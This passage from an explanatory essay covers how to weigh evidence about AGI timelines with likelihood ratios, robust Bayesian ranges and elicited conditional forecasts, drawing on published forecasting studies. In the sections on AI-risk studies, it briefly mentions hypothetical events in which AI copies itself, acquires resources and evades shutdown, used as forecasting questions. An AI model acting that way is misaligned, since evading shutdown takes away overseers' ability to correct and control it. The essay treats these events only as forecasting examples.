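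In the example, "this is a trick deck" can be treated as a composite hypothesis with 52 versions, one for each card. Taking the best version gives a ratio of 52 whichever card is drawn. Averaging over the versions with equal weights gives the ace of diamonds a probability of 1/52, the same as for a normal deck, so the ratio is 1. If the chance of a trick deck was 1% before the draw, it is still 1% afterwards, but that 1% is now all on the ace of diamonds version, under which the next draw must also be the ace of diamonds. If someone puts the card back, reshuffles and draws the ace of diamonds again, the chance of a trick deck rises to about 34%.

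Chugg and colleagues use betting to explain what is wrong with the 52. The ratio can be read as the payoff, in dollars, from a $1 bet against the normal deck. If the deck is normal, a fair bet returns no more than $1 on average. The best-model bet is unfair because it returns $52 every time. A bet on one trick deck chosen in advance is fair because it pays $52 once in 52 draws and nothing otherwise. When the hypothesis being bet against is true, a fair bet pays $20 or more at most 5% of the time.

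The averaged ratio in the running example is a fair bet against long timelines, but only on average over the forecaster's weights. In long worlds, a high score pays $2 a quarter of the time and a low one pays 67 cents the rest of the time, which comes to $1. But in the long worlds where F is right, high scores are much more common:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.67 ≈ 1.47

If AI is advancing fast but AGI is still decades away, this forecaster will tend to drift toward short timelines. No arithmetic can prevent this, because the forecaster is wrong about the world and the drift will seem reasonable to them.

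Chugg and colleagues also describe a more cautious method, which averages over the models of the hypothesis in the numerator and uses the best-fitting model of the hypothesis in the denominator. As a bet against long timelines, this ratio is fair whichever long model is right. For the high score, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83 for short over long and 0.25 / 0.60 ≈ 0.42 for long over short. Both are below 1, so the method gives no evidence for either hypothesis. This caution may suit a drug trial, where researchers can enroll more patients, better than a forecaster who has only a handful of releases.

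AI forecasting has its own trick decks. After a high score, someone with long timelines might propose that AI was always going to reach 70% on this benchmark and then stall. The new model gives the score a probability of 1, so the best-model ratio of short to long falls from 1 to 0.6. People with short timelines can then invent a model of their own and bring it back to 1. Under averaging, the effect depends on the weight:

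| Weight of the invented model within long | Likelihood under long | Ratio of short to long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.8 |

Averaging doesn't protect against a forecaster who picks the 50% after seeing the score. One check is to ask which models the forecaster would have invented after other scores. If a score of 40% would have prompted a model that predicts a stall at 40%, all such models have to share the probability the forecaster would have given beforehand to a stall at some score. The forecaster can also treat the new model like the ace of diamonds deck and test it on later results. A model that predicts a stall at 70% gains support if the next releases stay there.

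### Vague hypotheses and Lindley's paradox

Averaging has its own problem, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley. Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses. A standard significance test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The best-fitting probability of heads, 0.51, makes the result about 7 times as probable as a fair coin does. But if the hypothesis that the coin is biased gives equal weight to every probability of heads from 0 to 1, the averaged likelihood ratio favors the fair coin by about 11 to 1.

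Only biases between 0.50 and 0.52 fit the result better than a fair coin. They make up 2% of the range, and most of the other 98% fit very badly, which lowers the average. Spreading the weight over biases from 0.48 to 0.52 instead gives a ratio of about 2.3 in favor of bias.

A vague timeline hypothesis can similarly get too low a likelihood if a forecaster spreads its weight too widely. Suppose that under the short hypothesis, METR's time horizon will double every 3 to 5 months next year, with every value in that range equally probable. The forecaster has no clear idea what to expect under the long hypothesis and spreads its weight evenly from 3 to 43 months. If the measured doubling time is between 4 and 5 months, the likelihoods are 1/2 and 1/40, a ratio of 20 in favor of short timelines. But if the forecaster's real view of the long hypothesis was more like 3 to 13 months, the ratio should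 have been 5.

It makes sense for a vague hypothesis to lose to a precise one that turned out right, because the precise one made the riskier prediction. The best-model ratio can't give credit for that risk. In this example it would be 1, because both hypotheses include the observed doubling time. Bickel lists this inability to favor a precise hypothesis over its alternative among the problems his 2014 paper tries to solve. It is a mistake to give the long hypothesis a wide spread out of modesty, because almost any definite result will then count against it.

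### Leaving the weights open

In robust Bayesian analysis, the forecaster averages using each set of weights they consider reasonable, then reports the lowest and highest likelihood ratios. This range can still show which hypothesis the evidence favors, as in an example from *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*. A coin toss comes up heads, which has a probability of 1 or 3/4 under two versions of a hypothesis about Alice's coin, and 1/2 under a rival hypothesis. The ratio is between 1.5 and 2 whatever the weights, so heads favors the hypothesis about Alice's coin.

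In the running example, the range with no limits on the weights runs from 1/6 to 6. That is no help, but forecasters are rarely so ignorant. Most would at least agree that the fast model has more weight within the short hypothesis than within the long one. Many might also accept the dates that each model implies (a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 under F and 10% under S, and so on) while disagreeing about which model is right:

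| What the forecaster accepts | Range for short over long |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the weights | 0.17 to 6 |
| F has at least as much weight within short as within long | 1 to 6 |
| The dates each model implies, with any prior for F | 1 to 2.4 |
| Those dates, with a prior for F between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Those dates, with a prior for F of 0.5 | 2 |

The result depends mostly on the third row. Both sets of weights use the same prior for F, so F can't have a high weight in one hypothesis and an unrelated weight in the other. People who disagree completely about how fast AI is progressing can therefore agree that this score favors short timelines by at most a factor of 2.4 and doesn't favor long ones.

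The dates are also uncertain. Suppose F gives the short hypothesis 0.3 to 0.5 and the long one 0.2 to 0.4, while S gives them 0.05 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8, respectively. With a prior for F between 0.3 and 0.7, the range widens to about 1.1 to 3.4, which is still above 1.

A range is easy to misuse when the forecaster updates their odds. A prior for F of 0.3 implies prior odds of short to long of 0.33 and a likelihood ratio of 2.3. A prior of 0.7 implies odds of 0.74 and a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying within each pair gives new odds of 0.77 and 1.16. Someone who instead multiplied the two lowest numbers and the two highest would get a range of 0.5 to 1.7, much wider than their beliefs justify.

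The limits are opinions too, and a forecaster can get almost any range by moving them. But it is easier to agree that F's prior lies between 0.3 and 0.7 than that it is 0.5. Zhang mentions Royall's observation that the odds can move in either direction, depending on the prior, unless one hypothesis dominates the other. A range shows whether the direction depends on the prior for a particular release. If the range includes 1 even under limits that everyone accepts, the forecasters should argue about the models before they argue about the release.

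### Models nobody has listed

All these calculations assumed that F or S is right. Suppose instead that 20% of each hypothesis belongs to the catch-all, and that the unlisted models give the high score a probability of 0.3:

Short: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46

Long: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26

The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. The 0.3 is hard to justify. Placing it between the probabilities under S and F amounts to guessing that the unlisted models resemble the listed ones, but the catch-all is included because they may not.

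To help set the 20%, a forecaster could go back over earlier releases and count how often all the listed models gave the actual result a very low probability. If that happened often, the catch-all should be large. But the track record can't show whether such surprises are more common in worlds where AGI comes early, because nobody yet knows whether ours is one of them.

The exact figure matters less than whether it is the same for both hypotheses. If it is, the ratio stays between 1.5 and 2 as the figure goes from 1 to 0. If the unlisted short and long models can each give the score any probability, the ratio can be anywhere from 1 to 3. So the assumption that needs defending is that the unlisted models give the score the same probability under both hypotheses. That seems a reasonable default for an ordinary benchmark score, but it is much less safe for a startling release.

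Taking the best model fails here because each hypothesis surely includes some model nobody has thought of that gave the score a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every release.

A forecaster who can't defend any number for the catch-all can still report that the ratio is 2 if one of the listed models is right. The prior odds must then also be conditional on a listed model being right. With a 20% catch-all in each hypothesis, those odds are still 1:2, and the score moves them to 1:1. The effect of the score on the overall odds remains unknown.

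The catch-all also limits how much weight people can give to models they think of later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. The disease becomes an explicit explanation for a patient's symptoms, and the catch-all shrinks to the causes that are still unknown. Similarly, a model of AI progress that someone invents after a release should take its weight from the catch-all. If the catch-all had 20% of the long hypothesis's weight, the new model can have at most 20%, and the ratio for the high score can't fall below 1.

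You can find evidence against a model without having an alternative. Chugg and colleagues describe work by Ryabko and Monarev, who found that ordinary file compression software could shrink the output of standard random number generators. Random bits hardly ever compress by much, so this is strong evidence that the output isn't random, even though nobody believes the compression software describes how the generators work.

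A bet against a model of AI progress works the same way. Even the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November. According to the model, a $1 bet paying $25 if that happened would have been fair or slightly worse than fair. On Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's assessment, the bet would have paid out, which would be evidence against the model by a factor of 25, and nobody would need to guess what the catch-all predicted. But nobody is known to have placed that bet in August, and choosing 1.7 as the threshold after METR's result came out is too much like naming the trick deck after seeing the card.

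## What forecasters with short and long timelines predict

People's forecasts are another source of likelihoods. A forecaster who has no model of progress can ask others how probable a release would be if AGI arrived by 2030, and how probable if it arrived after 2040 or never. Or they can ask how the release would change someone's forecast for AGI, and use Bayes' rule to turn the answer into a likelihood ratio.

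### From conditional forecasts to a ratio

The conversion divides the odds after the observation by the odds before it:

P(E|H) / P(E|not H) = odds of H given E / odds of H

Take someone with the beliefs of the running example. They give AGI by 2030 a 25% chance, and say they would raise this to 35.7% if an AI scored at least 70% on the hard benchmark:

Odds before: 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333

Odds after: 0.357 / 0.643 = 0.556

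Ratio: 0.556 / 0.333 ≈ 1.67

Averaging over the models gave the same ratio for the short hypothesis against everything else. To compare short with long timelines, the person also has to say how the score would change their forecast for AGI after 2040 or never. If that forecast would fall from 50% to 35.7%, the odds of short to long timelines would rise from 1:2 to 1:1, so the ratio is 2.

Dividing the probabilities instead of the odds gives 0.357 / 0.25, or about 1.43. This is the score's likelihood under the short hypothesis divided by the score's overall probability. The overall probability already includes the short hypothesis, so this ratio understates the evidence. The two methods give nearly the same result when the hypothesis is very improbable. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the probability by 10 and the odds by 10.1.

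Conditional forecasts also have to agree with each other. If the high score has a 35% chance, the forecasts for AGI by 2030 after a high and a low score must average out to today's 25%:

0.35 × 0.357 + 0.65 × P(short | low score) = 0.25

P(short | low score) ≈ 0.19

If a high score would raise someone's 25% forecast, a low score must lower it, because the current forecast has to equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts they would hold after each result. This also limits how far likely news can move a forecast. If the high score had an 80% chance, it could raise a 25% forecast to at most 0.25 / 0.80, or about 31%.

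*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives an example that passes this check. Alice thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast would rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these forecasts average 20%. The likelihood ratio for catastrophe is about 1.6 if AI shows this behavior and 0.74 if it doesn't.

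A group's medians can fail this check even if every member's forecasts pass it, for the same reason that multiplying LEAP's medians gave only a rough answer. In the same study, the worried group's median probability for a similar event was 40%. Its median forecasts for catastrophe were 20% if the event happened and 12% if it didn't, which average about 15% when weighted by that 40% chance. But its median unconditional forecast was 25% at the start of the study and 20% at the end.

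### Camps and hypotheses

The likelihood of an AI development under a long-timelines hypothesis is the probability anyone should give it if they suppose that AGI comes after 2040. This is easy to confuse with the probability that people with long timelines actually give it. Those people usually give AGI by 2030 some probability too, and their forecast for next year's AI averages over every date they consider possible.

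In the table below, two forecasters accept everything in the running example except the prior for the fast model F:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for F | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| AGI by 2030 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| AGI after 2040 or never | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| High score, overall | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| High score, supposing AGI by 2030 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| High score, supposing AGI after 2040 or never | 0.42 | 0.15 |
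| Ratio of short to long | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Dividing A's overall prediction by B's gives 2.5, which is higher than either forecaster's own ratio. The 2.5 measures how strongly a high score favors A's whole set of beliefs over B's, not how strongly it favors AGI by 2030 over AGI after 2040.

People with short and long timelines can also make the same prediction about a release that is good evidence of when AGI will arrive. Suppose one person thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and gives the release a 50% chance if AGI arrives by then and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Another thinks there is only a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and gives the release a 76% chance if AGI arrives by then and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Overall, both give the release a 40% chance, so they have no reason to bet against each other on it. But both think the release is about twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as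 if it doesn't.

Forecasters can give different answers even when they suppose the same AGI date. If AGI comes after 2040, A gives the high score a probability of 0.42, while B gives it only 0.15. A thinks that in this case progress is probably fast and something else delays AGI, while B thinks progress is probably slow. A survey should therefore ask forecasters with short timelines and those with long timelines to answer for both an early and a late AGI date.

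### The search for near-term disagreements

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The participants included Sayash Kapoor, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Carlini then brought Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland together with Kapoor and Narayanan to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025.

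The essay's test is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. The authors agreed on these expectations, among others:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat expert humans on all the benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
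- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.
- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically, and will not work alone for long periods.

Recent progress already contradicts some of this list. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refutes a well-known conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is. This independent discovery came more than two years before the date in the essay, though it was in theoretical computer science, where a proof is enough to establish a result. Discoveries that need laboratory experiments may take longer. The week-long tasks that AI can now finish and the acceleration METR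 found at Anthropic also count against the last item.

The benchmark prediction looks on course. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, is one of the tests the essay mentions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools. The flight-booking prediction is harder to judge, because the essay says only that it wouldn't be very surprising if AI still failed at the end of 2029.

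One camp has since abandoned the shared 2025 forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, a similar milestone, before 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier forecast.

The agreement was also between forecasters rather than between hypotheses. When the essay appeared, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Larsen and Lifland thought strong AGI would probably arrive after 2030, so their predictions for 2027 were mostly about worlds where the short hypothesis is false.

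### Updating through an imagined future

The 2023 dialogue by Habryka and colleagues came closer to eliciting likelihood ratios. Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario ending in superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026, and all three forecasters said what probability they would give "AGI by 2027" as each stage came true:

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
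| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 can use a screen, mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: a version that works as a general assistant becomes a sensation | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and it roughly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
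| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all of one company's machine-learning research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The conversion formula shows that the forecasters mostly agreed about the evidence. From the start to stage 4, the odds of AGI by 2027 rather than at any later date rise by a factor of 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and 6.7 for Erdil. These factors are the likelihood ratios for the first four stages together. Much of the disagreement about AGI by 2027 was in the prior odds, which ran from 1:1 for Kokotajlo to about 1:16 for Erdil.

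Stage 5, by contrast, multiplies Erdil's odds by 44, but Kokotajlo's and Cotra's by only a little over 2. Erdil explained that an AI doing basically all the work of an AI company would almost certainly already be AGI. If it could do only the research and not the company's other tasks, Erdil would update slightly or not at all. Reading one sentence differently can therefore change the ratio from about 1 to 44.

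The participants complained that the stages were vague, and Kokotajlo later clarified that the scenario was a thought experiment, not a median forecast. He has since judged that AI development had reached roughly stage 4, a few months behind the scenario. This doesn't justify Erdil applying the full factor of 6.7, because the stages included dates, and reaching a stage late is weaker evidence for AGI by 2027 than reaching it on time.

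Erdil also described a median future, in which AI companies might each earn about $30 billion a year by around 2033 and AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2028. OpenAI's annualized revenue had already reached about two thirds of that amount by the end of 2025. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that two Chinese systems earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad.

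Fast progress on revenue and mathematics led Erdil to shorten the median forecast for automating remote jobs from 40 years away to 30. Erdil said the change wasn't larger because progress on working coherently over long tasks was still roughly on trend. So an accurate revenue forecast would have been little help in predicting Erdil's date for AGI, which depended more on coherence over long tasks.

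After the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a test on which they did disagree. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't code. He expected that within four years, by late 2027, AI assistants could replace the engineers, so that he only had to design the experiments and interpret the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's if it didn't.

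Coding agents that finish a week's work probably already meet much of this description, which favors Kokotajlo. The description was a good test of the two models. If Kokotajlo gave success within four years a 70% chance and Erdil gave it 15% (the exact figures are invented), success favors Kokotajlo's model by nearly 5 to 1. It would favor AGI by 2030 over AGI after 2040 by a smaller ratio, because each model allows both.

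### Two studies of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute published two larger elicitation studies in 2024. Both concern the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, so their numbers aren't likelihood ratios for AGI dates. They are still useful because they measured how much the answers to near-term questions would change people's minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups debated and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their forecasts. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median skeptic spent 80. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several participants attributed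 their changes to outside events, such as governments' growing interest in AI risk.

The study scores each question by its value of information, which is how much the answer should change a person's forecast on average:

value = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Here p is the person's current forecast, q is their forecast after learning the answer, and D measures the distance between the two. Dividing a question's value by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen gives a score as a percentage of the maximum. Alice's question about AI copying itself scores about 2%. In the running example, learning whether an AI reaches 70% on the benchmark would score a little under 3% as a guide to AGI by 2030.

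This measure is useful alongside the likelihood ratio because a large ratio is of little use if the event is very unlikely. The skeptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators such as METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance by 2030. The question was still one of the best for reducing the disagreement between the groups, though for the median pair of opponents the expected reduction was only about 1.2 percentage points out of a gap of 22.7.

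Participants' own best questions did better. At least half of the worried participants had a best question that scored at least 5.3%, and at least half of the skeptics had one that scored at least 9.5%. To produce a score of this size, a skeptic at 1% might give an event a 20% chance and expect it to raise their forecast to 3.4%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Useful questions therefore existed, but participants differed on which ones they were.

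Familiar AI milestones scored badly. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether AI would write several review articles and top-ten phone apps. Both groups also thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, with median probabilities of 10% for the worried group and 20% for the skeptics. An event that surprises both groups can still barely change their disagreement about the far future.

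McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024) to find better questions. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change the person's forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own forecasts.

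The team compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

The scores were small despite the ninefold difference. The best popular question scored 0.28% of the maximum, and a well-known bet on whether AI will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 scored 0.27%. The forecasters were very unsure whether AI would pass, giving it a 40–50% chance, but learning the answer would hardly have changed their minds. A question about whether AI would restrict many people's access to money, voting or travel scored 3.55%, although one unusual answer helped raise that average. The ranking of individual questions is unreliable because there were only eight forecasters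 and some of their estimates took less than a minute. The large average difference is more reliable and suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

### Why the camps agreed

One explanation for the agreement in 2025 is that worlds with early and late AGI look alike until shortly before AGI arrives. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two futures that fit this explanation. In both, AI takes over a growing share of AI research. In one, each improvement enables enough further improvement for progress to explode, while in the other it doesn't, and progress fizzles out. Early evidence that AI is doing more research fits both futures.

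Their report covers a CSET workshop in July 2025, apparently the same one, and finds that both camps could explain away contrary evidence. Someone expecting slow progress might treat AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress might blame the software tools. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see the start of an acceleration, and those who expect slow progress suspect that these were the easiest tasks.

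But the questions were probably also too loose to reveal the differences. In Asterisk, the authors call it "possible" that AI will saturate current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Someone who gives this a 30% chance and someone who gives it 90% could both agree, despite the threefold difference in their probabilities. People with different probabilities could also agree that nobody would be very surprised if AI failed to book a flight. The authors also described what each of them expected overall, so they could have agreed completely and still believed that a release was evidence for early AGI.

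The 2023 answers are evidence against complete overlap, because all three forecasters thought that events well before AGI would raise the odds of AGI by 2027 at least sixfold. Overlap seems the better explanation for ordinary benchmark scores, since most models of progress predict high scores anyway. For the speed of AI research and success outside software, the questions more likely missed a real difference.

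If AI progress speeds up a year or two before AGI, a world with AGI in 2030 could look ordinary in 2025 but should start to look unusual by 2028 or 2029. The camps are now closer to the point where their predictions must differ. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) take the letter to claim that the companies are close to fully automating this research, which is a near-term claim that people can disagree about.

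The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that good questions may be rare between people who disagree a lot, because if one question could settle most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. This is plausible for people who have argued for years, but it doesn't always hold. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think it very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree because they expect different things by 2030, so waiting until then would almost end their dispute.

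The results for AI risk may also be too pessimistic when applied to timelines. A skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, whereas someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance can consistently expect up to a 50% chance of raising it to 50%. A question about 2027 also covers a large part of the time until 2030 but only a small part of the time until 2100.

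### What to ask instead

A discriminating question has an answer that is uncertain now and has clearly different probabilities under the two hypotheses. The table compares two possible questions about the end of 2027, for someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance. The probabilities are invented:

| Question | Probability if AGI arrives by 2030 | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio for yes | Ratio for no | Value of information, % of maximum |
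|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI score above 90% on a current benchmark? | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 2% |
| Will an AI reach professional standard in an office job outside software, using no more examples than a human trainee? | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.59 | 10% |

A low benchmark score would be strong evidence, but it is unlikely under either hypothesis. The question about learning a job is about five times as informative as the benchmark question because either answer would shift the odds noticeably. The job question would still need a named occupation, a fixed set of tasks and an agreed judge.

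It also bears on one of the main disagreements in Habryka and colleagues. Kokotajlo asked Erdil to imagine an AI that had trained on several genres of video game and then learned to play a first-person shooter, a genre it had never seen, in about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would be a substantial reason to move toward Kokotajlo's dates. Cotra also expected slow progress on this kind of learning, and would have taken a breakthrough as a reason to shorten her timeline. Kokotajlo didn't think AGI depended on this kind of learning, so its absence would have changed his forecast much less.

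Questions about AI companies could also separate the hypotheses. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power companies devote to experiments that AI designed, and whether human researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do. If they do, AI research could speed up greatly without becoming fully automatic. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which means automating the work of making better AI. To turn that into a likelihood ratio, they would need to specify what counts as recursive self-improvement, set a date for it, and estimate how probable it is by then if AGI arrives by 2030 and if AGI doesn't arrive until after 2040.
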